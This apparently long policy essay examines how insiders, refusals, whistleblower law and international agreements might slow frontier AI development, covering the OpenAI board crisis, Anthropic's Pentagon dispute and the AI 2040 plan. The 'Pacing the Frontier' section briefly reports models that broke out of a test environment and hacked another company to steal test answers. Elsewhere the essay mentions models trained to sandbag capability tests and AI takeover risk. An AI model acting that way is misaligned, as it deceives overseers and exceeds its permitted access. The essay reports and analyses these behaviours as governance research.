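OpenAI's directors had unusually strong legal authority. A nonprofit controlled the company, and the directors' duty was to the nonprofit's mission of ensuring that advanced AI benefits humanity, not to investors. On 17 November 2023, four of the six directors dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them.

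The warning came from insiders. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist and one of the four, testified in 2025 that he had sent the independent directors a 52-page memo about Altman's conduct, based largely on material from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. He had considered removing Altman for at least a year and waited until most of the board was not obviously friendly with him. Helen Toner, another of the four, said in 2024 that Altman had repeatedly given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes.

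The insiders knew something and convinced a majority of the board, which had the authority to act, but the decision to dismiss Altman collapsed in five days. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, offered jobs to Altman and anyone who followed him. More than 700 of about 770 employees, including Sutskever, signed a letter threatening to leave. Many of them had expected to sell shares in a deal that valued the company at about $86 billion. Altman returned, and three of the four directors who had dismissed him lost their seats.

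The directors had persuaded one another but not the people whose cooperation they needed. They gave the staff almost no evidence, so employees had to weigh a vague sentence about candour against their jobs, their shares and a leader most of them liked. The board could not stop the work by dismissing Altman, because Microsoft had offered to hire the staff, who would have continued much the same research there if they had carried out their threat to leave.

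The case is an imperfect test of whether warnings of danger can persuade insiders. The law firm WilmerHale reviewed the dismissal and, according to OpenAI's March 2024 summary, attributed it to a breakdown of trust, not to concerns about product safety or the pace of development. A board with proof of an imminent catastrophe might have kept more staff on its side. But evidence of danger is seldom that clear, and a board that can't trust what its chief executive tells it is unlikely to get such proof in time.

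### Anthropic's refusal and its replacement

In early 2026 the head of Anthropic, who needed no persuading, refused an order from the Pentagon. He seemed to have leverage, because Anthropic's Claude was then the only AI model available on the US military's classified systems, according to Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma* (2026).

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the undisputed facts. In autumn 2025 the Department of War (the administration's current name for the Department of Defense) told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and let the military use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. On 24 February Secretary of War Pete Hegseth told Anthropic's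 chief executive, Dario Amodei, that the department had many other vendors who had never raised such concerns. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February. If it still refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, cutting it off from the department and its contractors, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions.

Amodei (2026) refused on 26 February in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*. He argued that the law had not caught up with AI. The government can buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI can combine them into a detailed picture of anyone's life. He also thought that current models were too unreliable to control fully autonomous weapons. He offered to help the department move to another provider, so he evidently did not expect his refusal to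 leave the military without AI.

The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced the designation. That same day OpenAI reached an agreement to supply AI for classified work, as its *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) explains.

Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had publicly supported the limits Anthropic wanted. TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* reported that nearly a thousand employees had urged the two companies to resist the military's demands, in a letter called "We Will Not Be Divided". If persuasion alone were enough to prevent substitution, it should have worked here, where the rival's chief executive agreed with Anthropic and many of his own employees were urging him to resist.

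The department took longer to replace the technology than the contract. On 1 May it announced agreements with eight companies, including OpenAI, Google and SpaceX, to put their AI on classified networks for "lawful operational use" (DefenseScoop, *DOD expands its classified AI work with 8 companies*, 2026). In September, Under Secretary Emil Michael estimated that about 90% of the work had moved (Vincent, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, 2026). In October the department told MeriTalk that it had stopped using Anthropic's products (*DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI*).

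The move therefore took seven or eight months. Anthropic's refusal led the military to change suppliers but did not leave it without AI in the meantime. The department required Anthropic to keep providing Claude for up to six months, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

It is harder to tell whether the department also got the two uses that Anthropic had refused. OpenAI's contract permits "all lawful purposes", but OpenAI says that it too rules out using its models for mass domestic surveillance or to direct autonomous weapons. It runs its models only in the cloud, keeps its own safety filters on them and has security-cleared staff oversee their use. Anthropic's restrictions were only contractual. The district court found that Anthropic could neither enforce them technically nor see directly what the military was doing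 with Claude. If OpenAI's safeguards work as it describes, they may restrain the military more effectively than Anthropic's did.

The contract's wording is weaker in places, though. It stops the AI from independently directing autonomous weapons only where law, regulation or department policy requires human control, and the department writes its own policy. OpenAI replies that the contract refers to the rules as they stood at signing, so later changes would not loosen it. On surveillance, Axios' *OpenAI-Pentagon deal faces same safety concerns that plagued Anthropic talks* (2026) reported that Anthropic wanted an explicit ban on collecting Americans' public information in bulk, and that the Pentagon refused. OpenAI's original contract covered only private information. On 2 March, after critics pointed this out, OpenAI and the department added a ban on deliberately tracking Americans, including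 with personal data bought from commercial sources.

The refusal may have contributed to that amendment by making people look closely at the wording. That would be a gain, but a smaller one than preventing the uses altogether, and it depends on terms that outsiders can't check. The other seven companies' terms may also be looser than OpenAI's.

The next refusal will probably have less effect. Michael told reporters that the department's mistake had been to rely on a single model, and the department now has several suppliers. Forethought recommends using several suppliers to protect against coups, but a government with eight suppliers can also continue without one that objects.

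Anthropic's lawsuits have not changed this. In August the district court held that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism, but added that the department was free to choose its AI vendor. In September an appeals court voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation under a different law. The majority held that this law does not require a bad motive on the supplier's part, and the dissenting judge disagreed (Steptoe, *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA*, 2026). Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). A victory could reduce the penalty for refusing, which would matter to the next company that considers it, but others could still do the refused work.

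Google's experience shows that when employees persuade a company to give up military work, competitors can take it over and the company can eventually return to the field. In 2018 thousands of Google employees protested against Project Maven, a military programme that used AI to analyse drone footage, and about a dozen resigned. Google let the contract lapse and publicly promised not to build AI for weapons. Palantir took on much of the work, and Maven grew into one of the military's main AI systems. Google dropped the promise in 2025, and a year later it was among the eight companies that agreed to supply classified networks.

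### "Pacing the Frontier"

On 28 July 2026 employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) reported 1,134 signatories on the first day, and Willison (2026) reported 1,324 a few days later. The signatories included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao. Anthropic and OpenAI also endorsed the letter.

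The signatories warned that automated AI research might soon advance faster than anyone could understand or control. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for slowing the whole field if necessary. They asked for this rather than for their employers to slow down because, they said, every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone.

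Persuading this many insiders would have been hard to imagine in 2023, and those who were persuaded asked for a structural measure. Amodei, one of the signatories, heads a leading company and could simply use his own authority if he thought it were enough. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, cites experts who think that no company can credibly slow down by itself and that companies want a neutral way to verify that everyone is slowing down. Anthropic also said that it could not credibly slow down alone when it withdrew its promise to pause.

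A leader has an obvious interest in believing that slowing down alone is futile, since it excuses carrying on. But leaders sometimes have more freedom to slow down than they claim. A week before the letter, OpenAI had disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and hacked into the company Hugging Face to steal the answers to the test. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), Altman said that the breach had forced OpenAI to pause its model training. So a leading company can stop for a while without an agreement, at least after a public embarrassment, but it probably can't stop alone for long enough to solve a difficult research problem.

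The support was also uneven. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by the blogger thezvi, reproduces a count from the first evening, with staff numbers taken from LinkedIn. About 9.8% of Anthropic's employees had signed, compared with 3.3% at OpenAI and 1.9% at Google and its AI laboratory DeepMind. These percentages understate the signatories' influence, because many of them were senior. But SpaceX, which now owns the AI developer xAI, was conspicuously missing. Persuasion works best on people who are already sympathetic, and a company where it doesn't work can take the place of one where it does.

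Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that superintelligence could kill everyone, criticised the letter for playing down the danger, objecting that a phrase such as "address emerging risks" could refer either to models that hack other companies or to machines that replace humanity. In thezvi's view, the ambiguity was deliberate and worthwhile because blunter language would have attracted fewer signatures. Both are probably right. Many insiders can agree to sign a vague request, but a government can then satisfy them by doing very little. By November Amodei was proposing specific legislation, which officials can clearly accept or reject.

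### What an employee can report, and to whom

Persuasion can fail because a leader already understands the danger and prefers to hide it. An employee facing such a leader needs someone outside the company to report to. Most whistleblowers raise the problem internally first. About three-quarters of those who have received awards from the US Securities and Exchange Commission for reporting securities violations had done so.

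Leaving an AI company to speak freely can be expensive. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later led the writing of *AI 2027*, risked millions of dollars in stock options when he left OpenAI to warn about its direction, according to the Center for Humane Technology. At the time, OpenAI asked departing employees to promise never to criticise the company and threatened to take back shares they had already earned if they refused. It abandoned the practice in May 2024 after Kelsey Piper exposed it in Vox. The following month, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published a letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence", asking for an anonymous way to report dangers to boards, regulators and independent experts.

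Ordinary US law seldom protects somebody who reports a danger that isn't illegal. The Center for Humane Technology notes, in a correction to an interview with Kokotajlo, that a private company must almost always have broken a specific law before its employees get whistleblower protection. No US law forbids training a superintelligence that might be misaligned. California's SB 53 and a proposed federal law, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, cover some reports of danger as well as reports of lawbreaking. The EU relies on its general whistleblower directive, which it has extended to breaches of its AI Act.

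| | California's SB 53 | AI Whistleblower Protection Act | EU directive and AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status in late 2026 | In force since January 2026 | A bill, introduced in May 2025 | Directive in force; express cover for AI Act breaches since August 2026 |
| People with protection | Employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents | Current and former employees and contractors | Employees, contractors, former staff, job applicants and those who help them |
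| Matters they can report | A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of SB 53 | A breach of federal law involving AI, a security lapse that could let someone steal the technology, or failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger | Breaches of the AI Act and of many other EU laws |
| Recipients | The state Attorney General, federal authorities, a manager, or a colleague with power to investigate | Regulators, the US Attorney General, Congress, or a manager | The employer or a public authority; the public in some cases |
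| Help after retaliation | Court orders and legal fees | Reinstatement, double back pay and damages | Remedies under national law; the employer must prove that it had another reason |

SB 53's main weakness is that it covers few people. In Kastner's story, the employees who switch off the monitors work on security and alignment, so some of them would probably qualify. A product engineer who discovered the same plot might not, and would then have to rely on California's general law, which protects reports of lawbreaking but not of lawful dangers. Contractors and former employees also fall outside SB 53's special protection. SB 53 makes retaliation against covered employees harder to defend in court, because once an employee shows that the report contributed to the punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same thing anyway.

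SB 53 does not protect disclosures to newspapers either, so it would not cover the employee in *AI 2027* who leaks the memo to the *New York Times*. The EU directive protects public disclosure if the authorities have failed to act in time, they are likely to conceal the evidence, or the public is in imminent danger. That exception is sensible for a danger that might develop within weeks.

Reaching the right recipient helps only if that recipient has the power to act. California's Attorney General can sue a developer for breaking SB 53, but the law gives no power to stop a training run. An employee could tell Congress or a regulator under the federal bill, but no federal agency has general authority over dangerous AI development. Congress could hold hearings and demand documents, which might embarrass a company into stopping or might lead to another divided committee.

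The European Commission has stronger powers. Its AI Office, which supervises the most capable models, opened an anonymous reporting channel in November 2025. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents, test a model, order a developer to restrict or withdraw it, and fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. But these powers come from the EU's authority over its own market, so they are less suited to an American company that keeps its most dangerous model for internal research, as OpenBrain does with Agent-4.

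### Reporting inside the company

Most employees complain internally first, so the quality of a company's own procedure matters. In July 2025 a coalition of whistleblower organisations and scholars began a campaign called Publish Your Policies. It found that five of the six AI companies it examined had not published their internal whistleblowing policies. The exception, OpenAI, had published its policy only after the scandal over its exit agreements. None of the major companies published figures on how many reports they received or what they did about them.

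Employees told the campaigners that they didn't understand their company's whistleblowing procedure, or felt uncomfortable asking about it. One expected subtle and indirect consequences for using it rather than open punishment. Such consequences are harder to prove in court than a dismissal. The campaign asked for very little, since a whistleblowing policy contains no trade secrets.

The law has since met some of the campaign's demands. SB 53 requires large developers to give covered employees an anonymous way to report concerns, to update each person who reports on the investigation every month, and to brief directors and officers every quarter, leaving out any who are the subject of the complaint. From 2027, California's Attorney General must also publish an anonymized summary of the reports employees make to the state. In Europe, the Code of Practice lists two signs of a healthy attitude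 to risk: telling staff about the whistleblowing policy every year and making the policy easy to find. A company can meet all these requirements without publishing its policy, so outsiders still may not know which companies have better procedures.

### Whether protection and rewards work

No one has good data on whistleblowing about catastrophic AI risk, because there has been so little of it. The nearest large body of evidence concerns fraud. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales examined 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. They started from shareholder lawsuits, removed those that looked frivolous, and searched the record of each remaining case to find who first exposed the fraud.

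Employees exposed 17% of the cases, while auditors exposed 10% and the Securities and Exchange Commission 7%, although finding fraud is part of their job. Journalists and industry regulators also exposed some, and no single group dominated. An AI policy that relied entirely on either official inspectors or employees would therefore probably miss a lot.

In 82% of cases where the name of the employee who exposed a fraud was public, that person said that they had lost their job, resigned under pressure or had their responsibilities changed significantly. Dyck, Morse and Zingales found that employees did not expose a larger share of frauds after 2002, when Congress strengthened job protection for people who report securities fraud.

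Money seems to have made more difference. Under the False Claims Act, a person who exposes fraud against the US government can receive 15% to 30% of what the government recovers. This applies to much of the healthcare industry, which bills the government for treatment. Employees exposed 41% of the frauds in healthcare, compared with 14% in other industries. Healthcare might differ in other ways, so rewards may not explain the whole gap.

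A later paper, *Cash-for-Information Whistleblower Programs* (2021) by Aiyesha Dey, Jonas Heese and Gerardo Pérez-Cavazos, supports the same conclusion with a better comparison. It uses US appeals court decisions that changed how much whistleblowers could expect to gain in different parts of the country. Higher expected rewards led to more lawsuits, and a larger share of them settled, so the extra reports were not simply bad ones. Protection can also help if it covers what whistleblowers actually lose. In a separate study of workplace safety complaints, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos found that employees reported more hazards when their state increased unemployment benefits.

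All these studies count only the wrongdoing that somebody reported or discovered. In later research, Dyck, Morse and Zingales estimated that only about a third of corporate frauds come to light. Also, unlike a fraud, which is illegal and leaves invoices and victims, a reckless decision to keep training may leave only a good-faith disagreement among colleagues about probabilities.

SB 53, the federal bill and the EU rules don't offer whistleblowers a reward. Adding one to SB 53 would achieve little at present, since a reward of 30% of its $1 million maximum penalty would be $300,000, and a senior AI researcher may have many times that in shares. Under the EU rules, a 3% fine on a company with revenue of $40 billion would be $1.2 billion, and even a tenth of that would compensate almost anyone. A large reward could encourage employees to wait for a danger to become a serious breach before they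 report it, so a law on catastrophic risks would do better to pay for early warnings. Such a law would be difficult to write, because someone would have to decide which warnings deserved a reward when no disaster had happened.

### When there is no breach to report

A whistleblower needs a fact that the people in charge are hiding from somebody who would object. The agentless stories often don't contain one. In the Production Web, managers buy software that makes their companies more profitable. They do so openly and legally, and each purchase looks sensible, so an employee with access to every company document would find no plot to report.

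The legal definitions exclude such cases as well. SB 53 counts a danger as catastrophic only if the harm could come from a single incident, such as a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control, so it does not cover a gradual loss of human influence over thousands of companies. The federal bill's phrase, a "substantial and specific danger", is broader but still fits badly when the danger comes from what all the companies do together and no company's share is substantial.

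Insiders can still reveal how quickly the process is moving. They know things a regulator can't learn from a company's accounts: how much of the work AI now does, which decisions people have stopped checking, and whether a manager nominally in charge ever rejects the AI's recommendations.

The AI Futures Project's *What you can do about AI 2027* recommends that government agencies and nonprofits regularly interview top researchers at AI companies. It also recommends that the companies report how much AI is speeding up their research, based on staff surveys and experiments. Neither measure requires anyone to accuse the company of anything. Companies already release some of this information voluntarily. Nolan reports that Anthropic said in research published in June 2026 that Claude was writing the large majority of the code for the company's own software.

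Voluntary disclosure lets a company choose which figures to publish and stop when they become awkward. Whistleblower law won't solve this problem, because an employee who reveals a lawful business secret can expect to be sued rather than protected. Routine interviews would therefore need a separate law that requires companies to allow them and protects employees who answer honestly. The same approach could work outside the AI industry, in a bank or an insurer, where staff could tell a regulator how many loans or claims humans still review.

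Knowing how fast automation is proceeding does not slow it down. A government that learns banks have stopped reviewing loans still has to decide whether to make them start again, and banks elsewhere may not have to follow. But competitors or countries that want to agree on a slower pace will need figures that each side believes, and employees are among the few people who can say whether the official figures are true. As automation proceeds, there are also fewer employees to ask. In the Production Web, the former staff have retired by the time anyone urgently wants to know what the firms are doing, so the interviews would have to begin well before then.

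## Agreements that let competitors slow down together

A developer that slows down alone delays the most advanced AI very little, because however long it pauses, the delay can't exceed its lead over its nearest rival. Suppose a company is three months ahead and pauses for six months to make its AI safer, while the rival continues at the speed the company had been going. The rival catches up after three months, and when the company resumes work, it is three months behind. The most advanced AI is then only three months behind where it would have been, and it belongs to the rival.

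Real leads are not much longer. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, written shortly after the "Pacing the Frontier" letter of July 2026, puts the American lead over China at four to eight months. The project estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if American companies stopped, because much Chinese progress comes from training on the outputs of American models (distillation) and from using algorithms that Americans discovered. On those figures, Chinese developers would advance at a third to two-thirds of the American pace if they had nobody to copy.

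A lead can also vanish in a day if somebody steals the model. Kokotajlo told the interviewer Luisa Rodriguez that security experts at the major AI companies assume China has probably penetrated their systems already. The companies avoid the security measures that might work because those would slow them down against competitors.

Nobody knows how long it would take to make superintelligence safe, but Kokotajlo's team thinks it would take longer than any of these leads. His colleague Thomas Larsen told Axios that development should take "maybe a decade or so" instead of a single year. The voluntary delays so far are much shorter. On 30 November 2026 Amodei announced that Anthropic had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*. A six-week delay would use up half of a three-month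 lead over a rival.

### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) describes this pressure with a small mathematical model. Each of n teams has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. That AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

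A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. If a rival succeeds, the team gets 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 it doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. If a team lowers its safety s by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning in a rival's place is worth s × e, so the expected gain is εse/µ. But the team already had a 1/n chance of winning, and its AI would now be more likely to fail if it won, so the expected loss is ε/n. Teams keep lowering safety until the gain no longer exceeds the loss, at s = µ/(en). If that figure is 1 or more, they don't lower it at all. With two bitter rivals (e = 1) and µ = 1, each chooses s = 1/2, and the chance of disaster is 50%. With five, it is 80%.

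A team that knows it is weak will drop more precautions to compensate. If every team's capability is public, the strongest team only has to stay far enough ahead that the second team cannot overtake it, and its safety level is the gap between them divided by e, up to a maximum of 1. A narrow lead therefore leaves little room for caution. The table shows the chance of disaster when µ = 1, calculated from the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues.

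| Teams | Enmity (e) | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Nobody can measure enmity or µ in the real world, so the percentages are useful only for comparing cases. For example, when five bitter rivals know one another's capabilities, halving their enmity lowers the risk about as much as removing three of them. Removing rivals usually means merging projects, which risks concentrating power.

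Teams in the model are safest when they know nothing, but this doesn't show that verification would make them less safe. They can learn how strong their rivals are, but not whether a rival has slowed down, because each team chooses a safety level once and can't respond to the others' choices.

Two recent papers by Fudenberg and Koh model competitors that can observe each other. In the first, *Racing to Ruin* (2026), two firms advance until they choose to stop for good. Each advance earns more profit but adds to the risk of a disaster that would end both firms' profits. If the risk is high enough, each firm wants to stop provided the other does. When each can see immediately that the other has stopped, neither goes past the point where a firm would no longer gain from continuing even if its rival stood still. A firm that stops there knows its rival will see it and will then prefer to stop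 too. If the firms learn of each other's stops too slowly, both may keep racing until the disaster happens.

Even two sensible firms will race to disaster if each suspects strongly enough that the other would never stop, whatever the danger. When trust is middling, better monitoring doesn't always help, because a firm that can quickly detect that its rival has stopped is tempted to wait for the rival to stop first.

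The second paper, Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), adds safety research that advances at a steady speed, and it lets firms pause and restart. If the risk of getting ahead of safety research is low, the firms race. If it is high, they can keep pace with that research without a government requiring it. At intermediate levels of risk, either outcome is possible. Secrecy makes restraint harder to sustain because a firm that can temporarily hide its internal models can build a larger lead before its rival notices and responds.

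Much therefore depends on what the competitors believe about the danger. People who favour racing tend to see a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reject this in *Against racing to AGI* (2025), arguing that racing increases the racer's own risk and makes its opponent more likely to race. In January 2026 Demis Hassabis, then the chief executive of Google DeepMind, said he thought he would advocate a pause if every competitor would pause too. Amodei agreed that this would be better for the world but added that an enforceable agreement was very hard to get. If they meant it, the companies need penalties less than they need proof that their competitors have paused too.

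Fear of falling behind can still undermine an agreement to slow down. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) describes an experiment in which pairs of people repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development. The unsafe choice was faster and had a higher immediate payoff, but it built up a private risk that could reach 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. The researchers concluded that a person's taste for risk only partly explained unsafe choices, which could also result from early habits, the opponent's behaviour and the fear of falling behind. Volunteers in an experiment have much less at stake than a chief executive, but they also face no pressure from investors.

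### What an agreement has to contain

An agreement needs a limit that both sides can state exactly, because each side will read a vague promise to "slow down" in its own favour. Limits on capability are closer to what people worry about, but a company could evade them by training a model to do badly on the tests. The AI Futures Project thinks auditors could probably catch this by giving the model extra training on the tested tasks and by using AI to search the company's research for signs of cheating. A limit on the computing power used for research is cruder but easier to check.

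Checking compliance is much easier inside one country. Auditors with the same access as employees could follow what a company does with its chips, and if the penalties were harsh enough, staff interviews and whistleblower protection might suffice. A foreign government is harder to check because it can tamper with its own data centres and with the supply chain. The AI Futures Project therefore wants engineers to develop hardware checks, such as taps on a data centre's network that show what its chips are doing. Even perfect taps would miss "dark compute", meaning chips that a country has kept out of the agreement. The think tank IFP recommends that the United States use its existing talks with China on AI to start preparing verification measures, which would be worth having even if no treaty followed.

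An agreement also needs a response to cheating. The simplest is to start racing again, and Fudenberg and Koh show that this threat can be enough to keep two firms patient. The threat works badly if the cheater is already far ahead when the others find out. An agreement could instead let its members shut down or destroy the offender's computing power, but they would need to be confident that the offender had cheated.

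Finally, each party needs a reason to sign. The party that is falling behind generally has the stronger reason, as Kokotajlo has pointed out, while the leader has to fear the technology itself. Anthropic has argued that the United States should first widen its lead, with tighter export controls, because it is most likely to succeed in engaging China on safety from that position. A wider lead might frighten China into a deal, but it might equally persuade China that a deal would make its inferiority permanent.

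### AI 2040: Plan A

The AI Futures Project released its own proposal, *AI 2040: Plan A*, on 9 July 2026, with the subtitle "The least bad plan we currently know of". It calls the plan a recommendation, not a prediction. In the scenario, a verified deal between the United States and China delays superintelligence by ten years. Without the deal, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030.

Under the deal, several companies in several countries keep building more capable AI systems, but slowly, and they have to make a case that each one is safe. The participating countries act through a body called the Consortium, which steers progress towards using more computing power and away from better algorithms. This makes progress easier to monitor, since data centres are large and an algorithm is only information. The Consortium also wants publicly released AI to be bad at AI research, so that users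 can't restart the race by themselves. At one point it halts the growth of capabilities entirely. Even so, the world gets very rich, with output growing about 200-fold during the 2030s, though few Americans still have paid work.

Under the plan, companies have to publish all their AI research. Outsiders can then spot a dangerous idea early, and a company gains less from finding a way to speed up, because its competitors can read about it. But the plan bans new advanced models with open weights, because inspectors could not watch every copy.

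To verify the deal, governments use nearly all AI chips for inference, which means running finished models instead of training new ones. They modify the data centres accordingly and monitor them through taps on the optical cables. The AI Futures Project calls these inference chips "dry tinder" because, if the agreement broke down, a country could turn its chips to AI research and advance extremely fast. The plan addresses this risk with mutually assured compute destruction, an arrangement in which the United States and China can each destroy the other's AI chips, but only by losing their own.

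One example of the deal at work comes in 2031, when a Chinese company gets promising results with AI that keeps learning after release. Such AI would be hugely valuable, but it would undermine the safety checks, which depend on studying a model before anyone uses it. Because research is public, people worldwide notice quickly. Chinese regulators think it's fine, but American regulators want to ban it. The dispute goes up to the US President, who phones Xi Jinping. They bargain, threaten and yell at each other, and Xi eventually agrees to a ban that applies to both countries.

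Plan A is a structural remedy, though it comes from the same team as *AI 2027*, the best-known leader-centred story. Its monitoring and threat of destruction would restrain reckless and careful chief executives alike. Yet the outcome of its hardest moment, the quarrel of 2031, still depends on two men talking by telephone, although the agreement gives them better information and more time than the committee in *AI 2027* had.

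Friedman reports in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that the team gives Plan A a 3% to 15% chance of happening. The team's analysis puts the chance of the agreement collapsing or becoming seriously impaired within ten years at about 48%, or roughly 6% a year. A deal with those odds would still probably gain several years, more than any single company or country could gain alone.

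### Would the deal hold, and what would it cost?

Friedman's own objection is that the plan assumes the political change it depends on. Even if inspectors could monitor a data centre, two hostile governments might not let them in. This objection seems right, and the team's low odds suggest that it would mostly agree.

*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* goes further and argues that Plan A is only half a deal. The plan explains in detail how each country could wreck the other's computing power, but it barely covers how they would settle a disagreement before it came to that. The only rule seems to be that countries ban whatever most of them consider unsafe, with votes weighted by "bargaining clout". Treaties normally exist to replace contests of bargaining power with something more predictable. Beijing would probably reject any procedure that suits Washington, such as giving other democracies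 a vote.

Kokotajlo replied that his team had debated how much structure to impose, that he would gladly adopt a better procedure, and that even a loose arrangement with open research would improve on the present race. He is probably right about the last point. But the critic also worries about whether anybody would sign. A government would have to accept the definite danger that its main rival could cripple its economy, to reduce a danger from AI that many of its officials consider speculative.

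The comparison with nuclear deterrence is also weak. Radar can detect missiles, and each side knows that the other has radar that can do this. Experts would probably disagree about whether an AI project had become dangerous. A country might therefore fail to act when it should, or use an ambiguous warning as an excuse to hurt its rival. If the Chinese economy depended less on AI chips than the American one, China might even gain an advantage from both countries losing their chips.

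In the scenario, China joins the deal because the United States has a significant lead in 2029 and falling behind has become frightening. The critic puts the American lead in AI at perhaps eight months and points out that China is ahead in batteries, industrial robots, power generation and much else. Chinese leaders may not believe that eight months would be fatal. Kokotajlo conceded that this would weaken China's reason to sign, but if China caught up, the United States would have more reason to sign.

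The most serious objection is that the deal, if it worked, could enable mass surveillance. By the 2030s people would use AI for business, engineering and politics, so a government able to read what passes through AI could read almost everything. To protect some private use, Plan A sets aside computing power equal to 100,000 H100s, a standard Nvidia AI chip, for consumers whose conversations nobody stores. The equivalent of another 100 million H100s would have a weaker, probabilistic guarantee of privacy, and up to 100 billion would have none. At that upper limit, only about a millionth of the computing power would have the strongest protection.

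Kokotajlo answered that the plan would still work with a much larger private share and even without the ban on open weights. He also expects surveillance to be worse under the alternatives, because Plan A spreads advanced AI among more companies and countries and lets the public see how they train it. One reader made the good point that any plan that avoids concentrating power has a neighbouring plan that is identical except that it gives more power to whoever carries it out, and those people will be choosing between the two. Washington and Beijing need the taps to trust each other, but only their citizens need the privacy rules, and those citizens have no part in the negotiations.

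Some critics think Plan A restricts too little. One reader, responding to the AI Futures Project's announcement on LessWrong, wanted to restrict what researchers may share. The reader argued that researchers who publish freely will eventually discover a way to build superintelligence on modest hardware, which would make monitoring data centres useless. Another participant objected that if the two governments learned of such an algorithm and kept it from everyone else, each could run it secretly. Restrictions on speech would also make it harder for outsiders to judge whether AI is safe. Plan A's alternatives include Plan S, a much longer halt, which a member of the project said might be the better choice.

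### Slowing down within one country

A country can start slowing its own AI companies before there is a treaty. In *How to pace the US frontier*, the AI Futures Project describes four ways the US government could slow American companies, and suggests starting with the simplest and moving towards the most difficult.

The simplest option is a temporary halt. The government would require companies to use all their computing power to serve customers, which would leave none for training or research. This could begin almost at once and would let companies keep earning money, but the project sees it only as a stopgap.

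The next option sets minimum shares of computing power for different uses. A company might have to spend at least 70% on customers and 25% on safety research, leaving at most 5% for making AI more capable. Companies could cheat by labelling ordinary research as safety research, and regulators would struggle to tell them apart. So the project would make companies publish the results of the safety share and most of the code. A company that hid other research there would fund it alone, but its competitors would benefit too.

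Instead of setting minimum shares, the government could let companies use only older models for AI research, perhaps those that finished training at least nine months earlier. The public would then have access to a model before companies used it to build its successor. The rule would have the greatest effect if AI progress became very fast, so people who doubt that this will happen have less reason to object.

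The most ambitious option limits risk directly. Independent assessors would estimate the chance that a company causes an irreversible AI takeover in the coming month, and the company would have to keep it below a threshold. The project's example threshold is about 1% a month, which compounds to about 42% for three companies over eighteen months. This is appallingly high, but the example assumes that the risk would be 75% at full speed and that the United States could get it no lower than roughly 40% while staying ahead of China. The option also requires assessors who can sensibly estimate the chance of something that has never happened, and whom neither the companies nor the government can pressure. Minimum shares are less precise but leave less room for favouritism.

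The project thinks the four domestic options can provide at most about a year of extra time, because China would catch up by then, while an international agreement could provide years or even decades. It still recommends starting with domestic measures, because China might follow, the auditors would gain experience, and American companies could use the time to improve their security. If Chinese dominance looked imminent, the United States could speed up again.

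Amodei's plan of 30 November is milder. It asks Congress to require risk assessments before companies train advanced models or use them internally, independent tests with government power to block unsafe models, evaluators inside the companies, and safety thresholds that companies must meet before going further. It also suggests that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop the next one. Amodei rejects a general pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first.

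The faster AI development is moving, the more a waiting period would slow it. If each generation of models would otherwise take six months, adding a wait of two or three months would reduce the pace by a quarter to a third. If AI had cut the cycle to one month, the same wait would reduce the pace by two-thirds to three-quarters. The wait would therefore have the most effect when humans were least able to keep up. A nine-month wait would slow development considerably more.

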